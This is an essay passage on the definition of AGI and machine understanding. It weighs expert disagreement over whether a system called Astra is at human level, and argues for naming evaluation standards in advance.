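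For a scientist who studies an LLM to learn how people think, the relevant definition is human-like understanding, which the delivery company could ignore. A model that makes human mistakes is more useful to the scientist than one that makes none, and a perfect exam score reached by an inhuman method would teach the scientist little about people.

Huang didn't say what decision should depend on his claim, so we can't use its purpose to choose a definition. We can still ask what the September evidence supports. Chen and colleagues' checklist for claims about machine understanding includes specifying the system, the target and the account, then narrowing the claim until it fits the evidence. For Astra's best-known result, the narrowed claim would be something like "Astra, with software that preserves its reasoning, can learn unfamiliar grid games in fewer actions than the typical person who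 finishes them." That would be remarkable, and it is much easier to check than "AGI has arrived".

### Why the definitions disagree more now

Twenty years ago, hardly anyone needed to know exactly what human-level intelligence meant. The definitions differed as much as they do now, but no program could hold a conversation, learn an unfamiliar game and write working software, so none met any reasonable definition. As systems approach the human level, they meet some definitions and not others, and the term becomes vaguer in use even if nobody changes what they mean by it.

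The specialists Musser interviewed after Astra's release disagree widely about whether AGI has arrived. Agüera y Arcas thinks it came with the first large language models, as he and Peter Norvig said in a 2023 essay. Joscha Bach, an AI researcher who has worked on AGI since its early days, thinks current systems don't qualify, because a truly intelligent machine would learn far more from far less text. Ben Goertzel, another pioneer of the field, finds that Astra speeds up his work but lacks a creative spark and does nothing he couldn't do himself.

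Agüera y Arcas judges by breadth, Bach by efficiency of learning, and Goertzel by originality, so they could disagree about whether a machine is at human level even if they agreed about every test result. Goertzel's reason for denying that a machine is at human level is also strange, because a system that could do everything he can do, only faster, would be well above most people in his field. His complaint about creativity is more relevant, though many people with ordinary human intelligence aren't especially creative either.

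Surveying experts doesn't resolve this. The language researchers surveyed in 2022 were split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could understand language, and no later survey seems to have repeated the question. If a new survey found a large rise in the share who said yes, the reason could be that new models had impressed researchers or that researchers had begun to use "understand" more loosely. To tell these apart, the survey would also have to ask which abilities, internal models or experiences respondents think understanding requires.

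### One standard, several, or none

Marcus wants to keep a single human standard. In *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, he uses a May 2023 definition of AGI as flexible and general intelligence that is at least as resourceful and reliable as a human's. He says that Goertzel and Shane Legg, who helped to coin the term, approved it at the time. A fixed standard has the advantage that a company can't meet it by redefining it when launching a product. But this definition is less clear than Marcus claims. It doesn't specify which humans set the level, or whether great resourcefulness can make up for poor reliability, and Astra's admirers and critics disagree on both questions. His ten tasks make the standard much more precise, but almost no human could reach the pass mark.

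Others would use several standards at once. Chen and colleagues say that their framework suits the view that "understanding" has more than one legitimate sense. In Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, the AI researcher Toby Walsh says that ARC-AGI-3 measures only part of AGI, and that the word "general" probably means there will never be a single test. Using several standards fits the evidence better than using one, since current systems are much closer to human level on some measures than on others. The danger is that people will wait for the results and then pick the standard that gives the answer they wanted. For example, a company could define AGI by mathematics because its model scores well there, or a sceptic could choose a test because the model hasn't passed it.

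A third possibility is to stop using the words. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, according to Tech Trenches. The Yale Review recounts that in the 1950s Herbert Simon and Allen Newell already preferred "complex information processing" to "artificial intelligence". Mitchell thinks the name "artificial intelligence" has shaped how people see the technology. Microsoft's chief executive has defended training AI on copyrighted books by comparing it to a person reading textbooks, and Mitchell points out that nobody could make this argument about a library. She considers a system's "capabilities" a less controversial subject than the nature of its intelligence.

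Researchers would lose little by dropping the term "AGI", since they can report scores for ten abilities, or a success rate on freelance jobs, without it. "Understanding" is harder to give up, because it often refers to whether a system that has done well so far will cope with a case that a list of capabilities doesn't cover. A hospital could stop asking whether its diagnostic software understood medicine, but it would still have to ask what the software would do with a disease it had never seen.

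The stronger case is for using several standards and naming the one that will count before the results come in. Whatever one thinks of their threshold, Marcus and Brundage named it in advance. They fixed the tasks, deadline and budget three years ahead and agreed to let judges they both accept decide who has won. Huang's and Brockman's announcements contain no criteria that a judge could apply.
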